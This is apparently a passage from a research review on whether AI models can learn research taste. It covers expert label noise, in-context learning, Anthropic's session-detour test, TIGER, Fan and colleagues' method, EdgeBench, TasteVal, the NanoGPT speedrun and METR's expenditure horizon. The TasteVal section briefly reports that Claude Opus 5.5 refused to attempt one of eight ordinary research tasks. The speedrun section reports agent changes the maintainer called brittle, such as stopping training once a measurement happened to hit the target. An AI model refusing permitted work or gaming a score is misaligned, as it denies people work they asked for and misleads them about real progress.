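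Noise in the expert labels makes scores on *TASTE* harder to interpret. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability *a*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *a* is about 87%. A perfect judge would then agree with the labels 87% of the time, and a model that agrees with them 60% of the time would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, a model that judged better than the experts could score well above 77%.

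The assumptions fail if experts share a mistake. Gong and colleagues argue that individual reviewers are noisy but that their field's combined decisions, over decades, contain a clear signal. Combining judgments removes independent errors but leaves the errors that everyone makes, and a model trained on the combined record will learn those errors just as well as it learns the correct judgments.

There may also not always be a better proposal. Baig and colleagues had a language model classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. Misreadings and confusing text accounted for 23%. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work on new problems. Those expectations are predictions, so disagreements about them fit the identity thesis easily. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Two researchers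 could agree on what a project would find and still disagree about whether to do it. A defender of the thesis has to say that they are predicting different outcomes, and then somebody must choose which outcome counts.

### Work that overturns its field

A judge trained on past approval could learn to reject the work that matters most, and its average accuracy would not reveal this. If one paper in a thousand overturns something its field believes, a test of 1,000 pairs contains about two such papers. A judge that always ranked them lower would lose at most about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

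A judge need not learn this mistake from its training data. A paper that overturned its field in 2005 has probably collected thousands of citations since, so a judge could learn what such papers have in common. Papers that are recognised late are harder to learn from. Tong and colleagues accept that some important papers get few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. They also list recognising distinctive ideas as future work.

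Gong and colleagues tested how quickly a model's judgement goes out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for a model trained on recent articles. Part of the gap may be due to the older model's smaller training set. The older model also rated too many pitches "exceptional". Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising standards and recommend regular retraining. Five years of ordinary change is a fairly gentle test, though, because management scholars still admired most of the same things in 2025 as in 2020.

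When they kept only the tenth of predictions in which the models were most confident, average accuracy across the fields was 94.6%, so they also propose letting the judge decide the confident cases and sending the rest to people. This protects an unusual idea only if the judge is unsure about it. If the idea looks like the weak papers in the training data, the judge may confidently reject it.

The *TASTE* data contain a little evidence about novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer. The answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but almost no correlation with most of the models' own preferences. The models could apparently recognise the novelty that researchers valued, but gave it little weight when choosing. Training on the researchers' choices might correct that, in which case human approval would make a model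 more open to new ideas. But a reader who likes new proposals may still reject one that contradicts what they believe.

Go gives reason for caution here, because the network that best predicted professionals' moves was the weaker player. DeepMind could show this because every game ends in a win or a loss. The closest equivalent in science would be to train a judge only on papers and citations from before a known reversal, such as the revival of neural networks around 2012, and see how it ranks the papers that caused the reversal. The underlying language model would also have to be trained only on text from before the reversal, which rules out every model these groups used.

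## Learning one researcher's judgement from context

A judge trained on citations learns what a whole field rewards, and stores it in its weights. A new member of a research group learns what its leader thinks is worth doing by reading the leader's notes and watching their choices. If the context thesis is right, a model with fixed weights could learn this from context too. Models can learn simple rules this way, but there is much less evidence that they can learn a person's judgement.

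### How a model learns from its context

The clearest experiments use linear regression. A researcher picks hidden coefficients, *w*, and gives the model example pairs. Each pair has an input *x*, which is a list of numbers, and an output *y* = *w* · *x*, which multiplies each number by its coefficient and adds the results. The context ends with a new *x*, and the model has to predict the matching *y*. Every training sequence uses new coefficients, so the model has to work them out from the examples rather than memorise them.

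Suppose the hidden coefficients are 2 and −1. The context contains two examples, (1, 0) with output 2 and (0, 1) with output −1, followed by the query (3, 1). The right answer is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

*Gradient descent*, the usual method of training a network, would start from a guess such as *w* = (0, 0) and repeatedly change it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error, each step adds α × (*y* − *w* · *x*) × *x* to *w* for every example, where α sets the size of the step. With α = 1, the first step adds 2 × (1, 0) and −1 × (0, 1), so the guess becomes (2, −1), which predicts 5.

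A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can reach the same answer without changing its weights. Its *attention* layers compare the current input with earlier ones and take information from each in proportion to how well it matches. In the simplest version, the match between two inputs is their product, *x* · *x*′. The new input (3, 1) has a match of 3 with the first example and 1 with the second. Multiplying each match by that example's output and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The two methods agree because, after one step of gradient descent from zero, the prediction is always α times this sum.

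*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proved that a transformer can compute one step of gradient descent on an example in its context, using a fixed number of layers however long the input lists are. A month later, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reported that a single simplified attention layer, after training on regression problems, performed identically to one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those it had trained on.

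One step was enough in the example because the two inputs don't overlap. When the examples vary a lot in one direction and very little in another, gradient descent may need hundreds of steps. If each layer performs one step, the transformer needs as many layers as steps. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) addresses this problem. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) gets around it by having the model write each new estimate of the coefficients into its context, where the next step can use it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers don't use gradient descent but learn a second-order method, which also takes the curvature of the error into account and needs far fewer steps.

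Whichever method transformers use, these experiments show that a network with fixed weights can estimate an unfamiliar rule from examples. A researcher's taste might partly be such a rule, with coefficients for novelty, feasibility and so on. But these networks trained only on regression, and the outputs they saw contained no noise. A language model has to recognise that a set of verdicts on proposals calls for something like regression, and the verdicts are often inconsistent.

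### The case for long context

A model can only learn from examples that fit in its context. In 2024 this limit rose to about a million tokens. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the two AI researchers argued that people had underrated the change. Douglas had worked on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken worked at Anthropic.

Douglas said that long context solved the "onboarding problem" almost instantly. A model with millions of tokens of a codebase in its context predicted the next token much better, an improvement he would normally expect only from a far larger model. He also described a test in which a model that could not otherwise translate an obscure human language at all learned it from material in its context, better than a human expert could in a couple of months. Patel added that no person can hold a million tokens in mind while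 solving a problem, so models were already superhuman in that respect.

The language test is good evidence that a model can learn a complicated skill by reading. But linguists write grammars and dictionaries for others to learn from, and hardly anyone writes a comparable guide to which research questions are boring.

Douglas himself was cautious about context. He thought it might give models a working memory that people lack without being the key to reasoning, and compared this to the difference between birds and planes. He also thought that unreliability held agents back more than short contexts did. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 35% of the time, but at 99% it completes them 90% of the time. A longer context helps with this only if it improves the individual decisions.

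### Choosing the next step in a research session

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test of such decisions on real research. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher followed a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.

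Anthropic showed several Claude models the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59% and Mythos Preview won 64%.

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post about the test, gives 50% for Opus 4.7 and 60% for Mythos Preview. It also claims that a score of 50% means the researcher's taste is no better than the model's. That would be true if the moments were picked at random, but Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Suppose a person and a model each choose badly a third of the time, independently of each other. When the person chooses badly, the model still chooses well two-thirds of the time, so it wins at least 67% of these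 comparisons although its judgement is no better. By that standard, even 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview matched the researchers.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If strong steps and detours were equally common, a model that won 20% of the time on strong steps and 64% on detours would win 42% overall. Anthropic warns that the test is not a fair comparison with people, and uses it mainly to compare its models with one another. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of the 129 comparisons than Opus 4.5 had five months earlier.

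The test on strong steps was meant to check whether the judge favoured Claude's suggestions, and the judge evidently did not always favour them. But in both tests the judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out, so it might simply have sided with the researcher after a success and against them after a failure.

The test is weak evidence for or against the context thesis, because all the models read the same sessions and differed in their training. To measure what a model learned from its context, Anthropic would have to vary how much of the record the same model reads and see whether its suggestions change. A large gap between models and people also seems to remain, since Anthropic says in its system card that Mythos 5, a later model, is still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and development.

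### Training a model on one person's ratings

Anthropic's test measures whether a step was good, regardless of who chose it. A model could also try to learn what a particular researcher would choose. When Baig and colleagues gave models a researcher's past scores and comments, most of the models learned little from them. Two methods from late 2026 are meant to improve on this. One trains a researcher's preferences into a model's weights, and the other infers them from a few comparisons.

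To get many opinions from each researcher, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected 400 real research requests and had AI models write five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. Three language models also rated the ideas and served as extra "researchers" in the experiments.

For each of these five, Gu and colleagues trained a *reward model* to predict the ratings, then used it to train a small idea generator by reinforcement learning, much as Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language so that promotional wording doesn't raise its score. A separate quality judge deducts points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing an impractical study.

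In one example, the generator was asked for ideas about building practice environments for AI agents that use software tools. The untrained version suggested making the environments more dynamic and adding more agents. The version trained on Claude Haiku's ratings proposed a controlled comparison of environments with explicit rules and environments where a language model generates what happens next.

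Once trained, the generator takes only the request and a literature review as input. Everything it has learned about the researcher is in its weights, so *TIGER* does not test whether a model can learn a researcher's judgement from context. Gu and colleagues also did not compare the generator with a model that had the researcher's ratings in its prompt.

On new requests, each of the two PhD researchers' reward models predicted which of two ideas its researcher would rate higher, with accuracies of 77% and 80%. Each model was also about 75% accurate on the other researcher's ratings, so most of what the models learned was common to both people.

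The researchers then compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older model than the leading ones. One researcher preferred the generator's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, for a total of 36 of 60. Choosing at random would give a total at least that high about one time in thirteen.

Gu and colleagues tested parts of the method by training versions without them and having one of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, compare these with the full version. Terra chose the full version over the one without the personal reward in 51 of 76 pairs, and over the one without the quality judge in 69 of 76. General standards of good research therefore contributed more than individual taste. The quality judge probably also kept the generator from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

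### Learning from fifteen comparisons

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked each researcher for far less, only 15 choices, each between two proposals. They also left the language model's weights unchanged. Their method separates the qualities of a proposal from how much each researcher cares about them.

The language model first scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. To compare proposals A and B, the method subtracts B's scores from A's, multiplies each difference by a coefficient, and adds the results. It predicts that the researcher will choose A if the total is positive.

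Suppose proposal A scores 3 for generality and 1 for novelty, proposal B scores 1 and 3, and they tie on everything else. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives +2 for generality and −2 for novelty. For a researcher with coefficients of 0.5 for generality and 0.3 for novelty, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the prediction is A. Swapping the coefficients gives −0.4 and a prediction of B. Two researchers can therefore agree on every score and still make opposite choices. Conditional rules can also add to or subtract from the sum when a proposal has a certain feature.

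The "privileged hindsight" in the title improves the scoring before any individual researcher is involved:

1. A "student" model scores or compares proposals using only what people could have known at the time.
2. The method finds the cases where its answers differ most from reference answers, which language models produced with knowledge of later events.
3. A "teacher" model, which can see later results and citations, works out what went wrong and revises the student's scoring guide, rules or stored notes.
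4. A check rejects any revision that reveals what happened later. The method keeps the rest only if they improve the student's answers on other proposals.

One revision limited the novelty score to 2 for a new arrangement of known techniques and reserved 3 for something like a new basic building block. The student can apply this rule without knowing how any proposal turned out. This stage also produces a set of average coefficients and rules. The researcher's 15 choices then adjust the coefficients and can add personal rules.

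Fan and colleagues tested the method on seven researchers in quantum algorithms, with ten new pairs of proposals each. As in Pan and colleagues' test, a prediction had to be right whichever proposal came first, and pairs on which the researcher was more confident counted for more. With GPT-5.5, the method scored 69.3%, compared with 47.9% for putting all 15 choices in the prompt and 48.1% for having the model first summarise them as a profile of the researcher.

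| Approach | What the researcher supplies | What the model reads in its context | Where the researcher's taste is stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 15 choices | The 15 choices and the new pair | In the context |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 choices | The proposals, relevant literature, a scoring guide and notes | In coefficients and rules outside the model's weights |
| Gu and colleagues | 2,000 ratings | A request and a literature review | In the weights |

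Nearly all of the method's advantage over prompting came from a good general model of what quantum researchers like, rather than from learning each researcher's taste. The average coefficients and rules scored 68.0% before the method had seen any of the researcher's choices, and the 15 choices added only 1.3 points.

The scoring also favoured the method. Swapping the proposals only changes the sign of the method's total, so it picks the same proposal in either order. Even with random coefficients it would score about 50%, whereas a prompted model that guesses afresh for each order would score 25%. The choice of language model also mattered. With Claude Opus 5, prompting with a profile scored 63.4%, only three points less than the full method.

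There are some signs of individual learning. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and disagreed on five. A single set of coefficients can't predict both sides of a disagreement, but the personal versions correctly predicted both researchers' choices on three of the five. Across all ten pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from four to eight for one researcher and fell from seven to six for the other.

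In a live trial with 20 researchers from several fields, the method and a prompted model given the same history each ranked proposals for each person to explore. When their rankings differed and one proposal attracted more interest, that proposal was the method's choice 68% of the time. Researchers showed interest by opening, refining or adopting a proposal.

In effect, Fan and colleagues perform a regression outside the language model, similar to the one small transformers can perform internally. Judging by their evidence, a general-purpose model does not yet do this reliably when simply given the examples.

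### Twelve hours of feedback

Fifteen choices contain very little information, and the model can't ask questions or try anything out. An agent working on a task can learn more because it sees the results of its own decisions. ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, built *EdgeBench* (2026) to measure how fast agents learn this way. Its 134 tasks took human experts 57 hours on average and include scientific data analysis, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games.

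Agents get at least 12 hours per task. They can test their work themselves as often as they like, and they can submit it to a separate judge that runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. ByteDance ran five models three times on each task. Individual runs were uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average best score so far followed a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^β)

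*S*ₘₐₓ is the maximum score the agent approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how steeply the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, the published averages fit a maximum of about 56, a halfway time of about 46 minutes and a β of about 0.87. That curve gives 39 points after two hours, 45 after four and 51 after twelve, all within a point of the measured scores. The agent gained about as much between the second and fourth hours as in the next eight hours.

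ByteDance explains the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task helps with related parts, while the amount left to solve shrinks. On a logarithmic time scale, progress would then be slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again at the end. The curve explained 99.8% of the variation in the averages, and curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within a point. But three other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the general shape than for this formula or its explanation.

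The claim about learning speed rests on a narrower set of 18 tasks, which ByteDance chose because different models made similarly poor first attempts at them, averaging about 7 points. ByteDance then measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a line fitted through the leading models, it doubled about every three months. Starting from similar scores reduces the effect of prior knowledge but doesn't remove it, because a model may know things that become useful only an hour into the task. Scores are capped at 100, so the trend can't last long on the same tasks.

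Another experiment gives the best evidence for the context thesis. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without interruption or made six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The uninterrupted runs averaged 43.0 points and the best fresh attempts averaged 36.1. The weights were identical, so the extra 6.9 points came from what the agent had kept in its context and files.

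In one run, for example, an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, but only 27 noticeably improved the best score. After several hours, the judge's feedback showed that the weakest component was the estimate of the two black holes' speed and separation. The agent concentrated on that component, raised its score from 64 to 89 within about an hour, and later moved on to smaller errors elsewhere. It got better at choosing what to try because the judge's feedback identified the weak parts, but a researcher choosing a two-year project gets no such feedback.

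### Memory between sessions

A model's context is limited in length, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless someone saves them. At the earlier estimate of 30,000 tokens a day, a million tokens would hold about a month of a new employee's experience. When the context fills up, agents usually replace older material with a summary, which may leave out details that matter later.

A longer context helps. ByteDance compared two versions of Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, one with a context of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. The million-token version scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Both versions could save files and notes, so written notes did not fully replace the longer context.

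Fan and colleagues' notes, which consist of a scoring guide, rules and examples, have the advantage of remaining available in later sessions, and a researcher can read and correct them. Deciding what to write down is difficult. In a test with a smaller model, accuracy rose from 53.8% with no choices from the researcher to 64.8% after 13, then fell to 59.9% after the 14th. The fall may be chance, since it amounts to three or four pairs, but Fan and colleagues suspect that later choices can interfere with what the method learned from earlier ones. They therefore recheck each new personal rule against all earlier choices and reject it if it makes a previously correct prediction wrong. After 15 choices, this check raised accuracy from 60.2% to 61.3%.

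*Continual learning* means that a model keeps learning after its release without losing what it already knows. This usually involves updating its weights, so that lessons no longer take up space in the context. None of these experiments shows a model doing this with a researcher's taste. *TIGER* trains once on a fixed set of ratings, and Gu and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. *EdgeBench* measures learning within a task, over at most 72 hours, and does not test whether learning from one task improves an agent's performance on the next.

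Learning after release also has a drawback, which Bricken pointed out in 2024. If a model learns from its context much as it would from training, a long enough context turns it into something like a new model, whose behaviour nobody has tested. The same applies to a model that updates its weights every night.

### What nobody writes down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for what people know but can't fully put into words. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes research taste as tacit: people form intuitions through long immersion in a community and find them hard to write down. Similarly, *EdgeBench* argues for studying learning on the job because published data leave out the trial and error by which experts reached their results. If so, a model could read everything a researcher has written and still miss most of what makes their judgement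 good.

However, knowledge that people can't explain may still show in what they choose. The two PhD researchers in *TIGER* gave no reasons for their ratings, yet more than three-quarters of the time, the reward models correctly predicted which of two new ideas they would prefer. Training the models took far more ratings than people normally give. If an idea takes 500 tokens, 2,000 rated ideas would just fit in a million-token context, so someone could test whether a model that reads them in context predicts preferences as well as one trained on them, which neither group tried.

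Ordinary records are harder to learn from because they rarely include the options a researcher turned down. Someone who has published five theoretical papers might love theory, or might never have had a laboratory. Even a laboratory notebook seldom mentions the experiments its owner considered and dismissed. Gu et al. and Fan et al. avoided this problem by showing researchers the alternatives and recording which they preferred.

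AI agents may make these records more complete. Anthropic could find 129 detours only because the sessions included the researchers' dead ends. An agent on *EdgeBench* can also learn from its own failed attempts, which a published paper would leave out.

But even a complete log records only what happened after the step the researcher took. In Anthropic's test, nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess how they would have turned out. For many software problems, Anthropic could restore the files as they were before the detour, follow the model's suggestion and compare the results. That would take more work than asking a judge, but it would test which step was better.

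## TasteVal and the efficient choice of experiments

The surest way to compare two research decisions is to carry both out. *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026, does this for whole investigations. It gives human experts and AI models the same problem and the same amount of computing for experiments, then compares how quickly their results improve. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less computing than the best experts to reach the same results. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the benchmark as one reason he now expects self-improving AI in 2027 rather than 2028.

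### Separating taste from coding

Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended problem from AI development, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret to keep them out of training data, but they published one task they had decided not to use. It supplies about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from which the researcher has to select 500 million to train a small language model. The model should predict good-quality text as accurately as possible, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu.

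The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, the Coder, programs it, runs it and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains little from being a good programmer. In the published example, the first experiment gives every language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, so the small model trains on the whole Zulu collection four to five times. The Researcher must then decide whether to filter out junk pages, cut Zulu's share or try something else.

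A run ends after 40 GPU-hours (hours of work on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor) or after five days of real time. The Researcher receives each attempt's score on one set of data, but the official result comes from a second set that it never has access to. There is no limit on how many tokens a model can write while thinking within the five days.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Before starting, the experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature. They were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

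Opus 4.8 scored almost the same when it did both the Researcher's and the Coder's jobs as when it directed a separate Coder. This suggests that keeping the Researcher away from the code did not hide much of the model's ability.

### How one score is computed

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. For each run, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores, *s*, and compare how long the expert and the model took to reach it:

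multiplier = (expert's GPU-hours to reach *s*) / (model's GPU-hours to reach *s*)

Whichever of them finished lower counts as having used all 40 hours.

Suppose a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert finishes on 1 after 40 hours. A model that passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes on 1.5 gets a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. A weaker model finishes on 0.6 after 40 hours. The expert reached 0.6 after 10 hours, so the weaker model's multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

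Each model attempts each task six times. Its overall multiplier is a geometric mean, taken first over the attempts and then over the tasks, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages 1.

The comparison works badly when the model and the expert are far apart. A model that never matches the expert's first attempt gets the same multiplier however poor it is, and a model that beats the expert's final score doesn't get a higher multiplier for beating it by more. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5, then convert the results into multiples of the expert's efficiency. If Opus 5 is 1.5 times as efficient as the expert on some task, and a newer model is twice as efficient as Opus 5, the newer model gets a multiplier of 3.

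Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3, equivalent to matching 40 hours of the best expert's experiments in about 17. The 17 hours was converted from an average rather than timed directly, and the conversion rates differ by up to a factor of nine between tasks. Results also vary greatly between tasks, so the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from about 35 hours down to 9. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its score. The standard was demanding because it compared a model's average attempt with the best of about three people.

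The difference in cost is much larger. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the graphics processor, and an expert's run cost $9,123, most of it salary.

### A small lead can save a lot of computing

Until December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. The models' final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

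| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (naive solution = 0, best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The two measures can change by different amounts because progress slows down during a run. Suppose an expert makes half of their progress in the first hour, then gains the same amount each time the hours double, reaching a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model whose score is always 14% higher than the expert's would reach 1 after about 16 hours, for a multiplier of 2.5. If its score were always 28% higher, it would take 8 hours, for a multiplier of 5. The multiplier doubles although the model's score improves by only an eighth.

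Something like this may explain part of the acceleration. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the multiplier roughly fourfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 1.6-fold, but the multiplier rose eightfold. The models may be improving about as fast as before, but at a stage where each improvement saves more computing. A laboratory short of graphics processors benefits from the saving either way, but the eightfold rise doesn't show that the models' ideas are getting better eight times as fast.

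Reasoning for longer raised the multiplier. Opus 5 scored 0.58 at its lowest effort setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the maximum setting, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. It often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, and the conditions under which it would stop early. Pan and colleagues had found that extra reasoning hardly helped models choose between two directions. *TasteVal* lets a model use its reasoning to design an experiment that will settle the question, which their test did not allow.

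### The dispute over the definition

Neil Chowdhury, who helped Jaffe and Sherburn build an earlier benchmark of machine-learning engineering, thinks the trend is highly important. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, says the test measures the optimisation of a metric. David Pfau, a machine-learning researcher, rejects the definition of taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn had conceded some of this in the paper. They define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and they test only the last two. Every task comes with a fast and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. They also attribute the progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They argue that the benchmark is useful whatever one calls the skill, because a researcher who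 needs half as many hours of experiments is worth as much as a processor twice as fast.

Hadfield-Menell's description is accurate, but optimising a metric can still take judgement. The score shows how good the last experiment was, but not which one to run next. OpenAI's o1 had the same metric and the same Coder as Opus 5.5, yet its multiplier was 0.07. It usually produced one working solution and then spent its remaining hours adjusting the settings.

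Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score on four tasks to find out how much the models depended on it. The models were told only that a hidden score existed, and they lost the data they would have used to check their progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts who set the standard could see their own scores.

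Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often assembled public data that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing measure is closer to what people usually mean by research taste, and Opus 5, the stronger model, did it better here.

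Pfau's objection is harder to test, because no experiment can show that a definition is wrong. Still, measuring taste in GPU-hours makes most sense where GPU-hours are scarce. Two leading competitors in a contest to speed up AI training told METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, that they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

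### Choosing experiments in the NanoGPT speedrun

The contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. One branch counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts at this branch by 18 models. Each had eight graphics processors and no internet access, and some attempts lasted more than a week. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600.

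Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%. Fable 5 ran three times as long as Opus 5, but both models still led the rest when compared on equal budgets of time, experiments or tokens. The order of neighbouring models is less certain, since two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day.

Nearly all the models proposed similar improvements, but they differed in what they tested and how they interpreted the results. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one unlucky run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 discarded a useful technique twice that way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the method had changed. Opus 5 reached a new record with a setting it had earlier ruled out, and Fable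 5 found pairs of changes that helped together even though each hurt on its own.

Training results vary from run to run, and a model that doesn't know by how much will mistake chance differences for real improvements. Prime Intellect had given the models a slightly high estimate of this variation. In 62 of about 100 runs the model measured it itself, and most of those runs ended up near the top. Jaffe and Sherburn saw the best human experts also measure the variation in their first experiment and later ignore any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in *TasteVal*, so a model can be more efficient than the experts but worse at judging whether a result is real.

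No run in the speedrun produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the models were incapable of one or the contest didn't require one. *TasteVal* had a similar outcome. Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5 to sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. It found no inventions, and there were none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs.

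But the human experts invented nothing in *TasteVal* either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. With 40 GPU-hours and a clear score to improve, good researchers apparently recombine existing methods. People had more time in the NanoGPT contest, which produced Muon, a training method that laboratories have since adopted widely. METR found that the later human records in that contest increasingly relied on original ideas. It also estimates, very roughly, that each 1% gain in speed takes about eight times as much work with an original change as with a borrowed one. An efficient searcher with a short deadline would therefore be right to borrow, and a measure of efficiency over 40 GPU-hours will mostly reward borrowing.

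### METR's expenditure horizon

METR's own measure, the *expenditure horizon*, is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. Agents typically improve a solution quickly at first and then level off, while people keep finding improvements, so the agent is the better use of money only below that budget.

METR tried this on the branch of the NanoGPT speedrun measured in seconds. It concluded from its interviews and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, and it valued that time at $2,500. It then gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each and started them from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026.

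Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. With that budget, it gained about 1.3%, as a person would. With the full $10,000, a person would gain 4%, but Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured them again.

These figures depend heavily on how much people have to spend to make progress. If a 1% gain cost them $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be only $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also thinks that its agents wasted money, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

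The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made and would have accepted about 70% of them, which accounted for roughly half of the speedup. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model developed by analysing how long each part of a training step took. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected some changes as brittle, such as stopping the training the first time a measurement happened to reach the target.

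An expenditure horizon assumes that people eventually overtake the agent. On four *TasteVal* tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn examined, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at every observed budget, so its horizon there has no definite value. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model METR tested, and the *TasteVal* problems were fresh, whereas people had already put hundreds of hours into NanoGPT. Both differences favour the agent in *TasteVal*. Even so, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 ranked in that order on both tests.

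### When the score is the wrong target

Another speedrun uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The aim is to train a network to label them with 94% accuracy in the shortest time on one graphics processor. The record was 1.98 seconds. Given 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Fable 5 lowered it to 1.83 seconds, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record.

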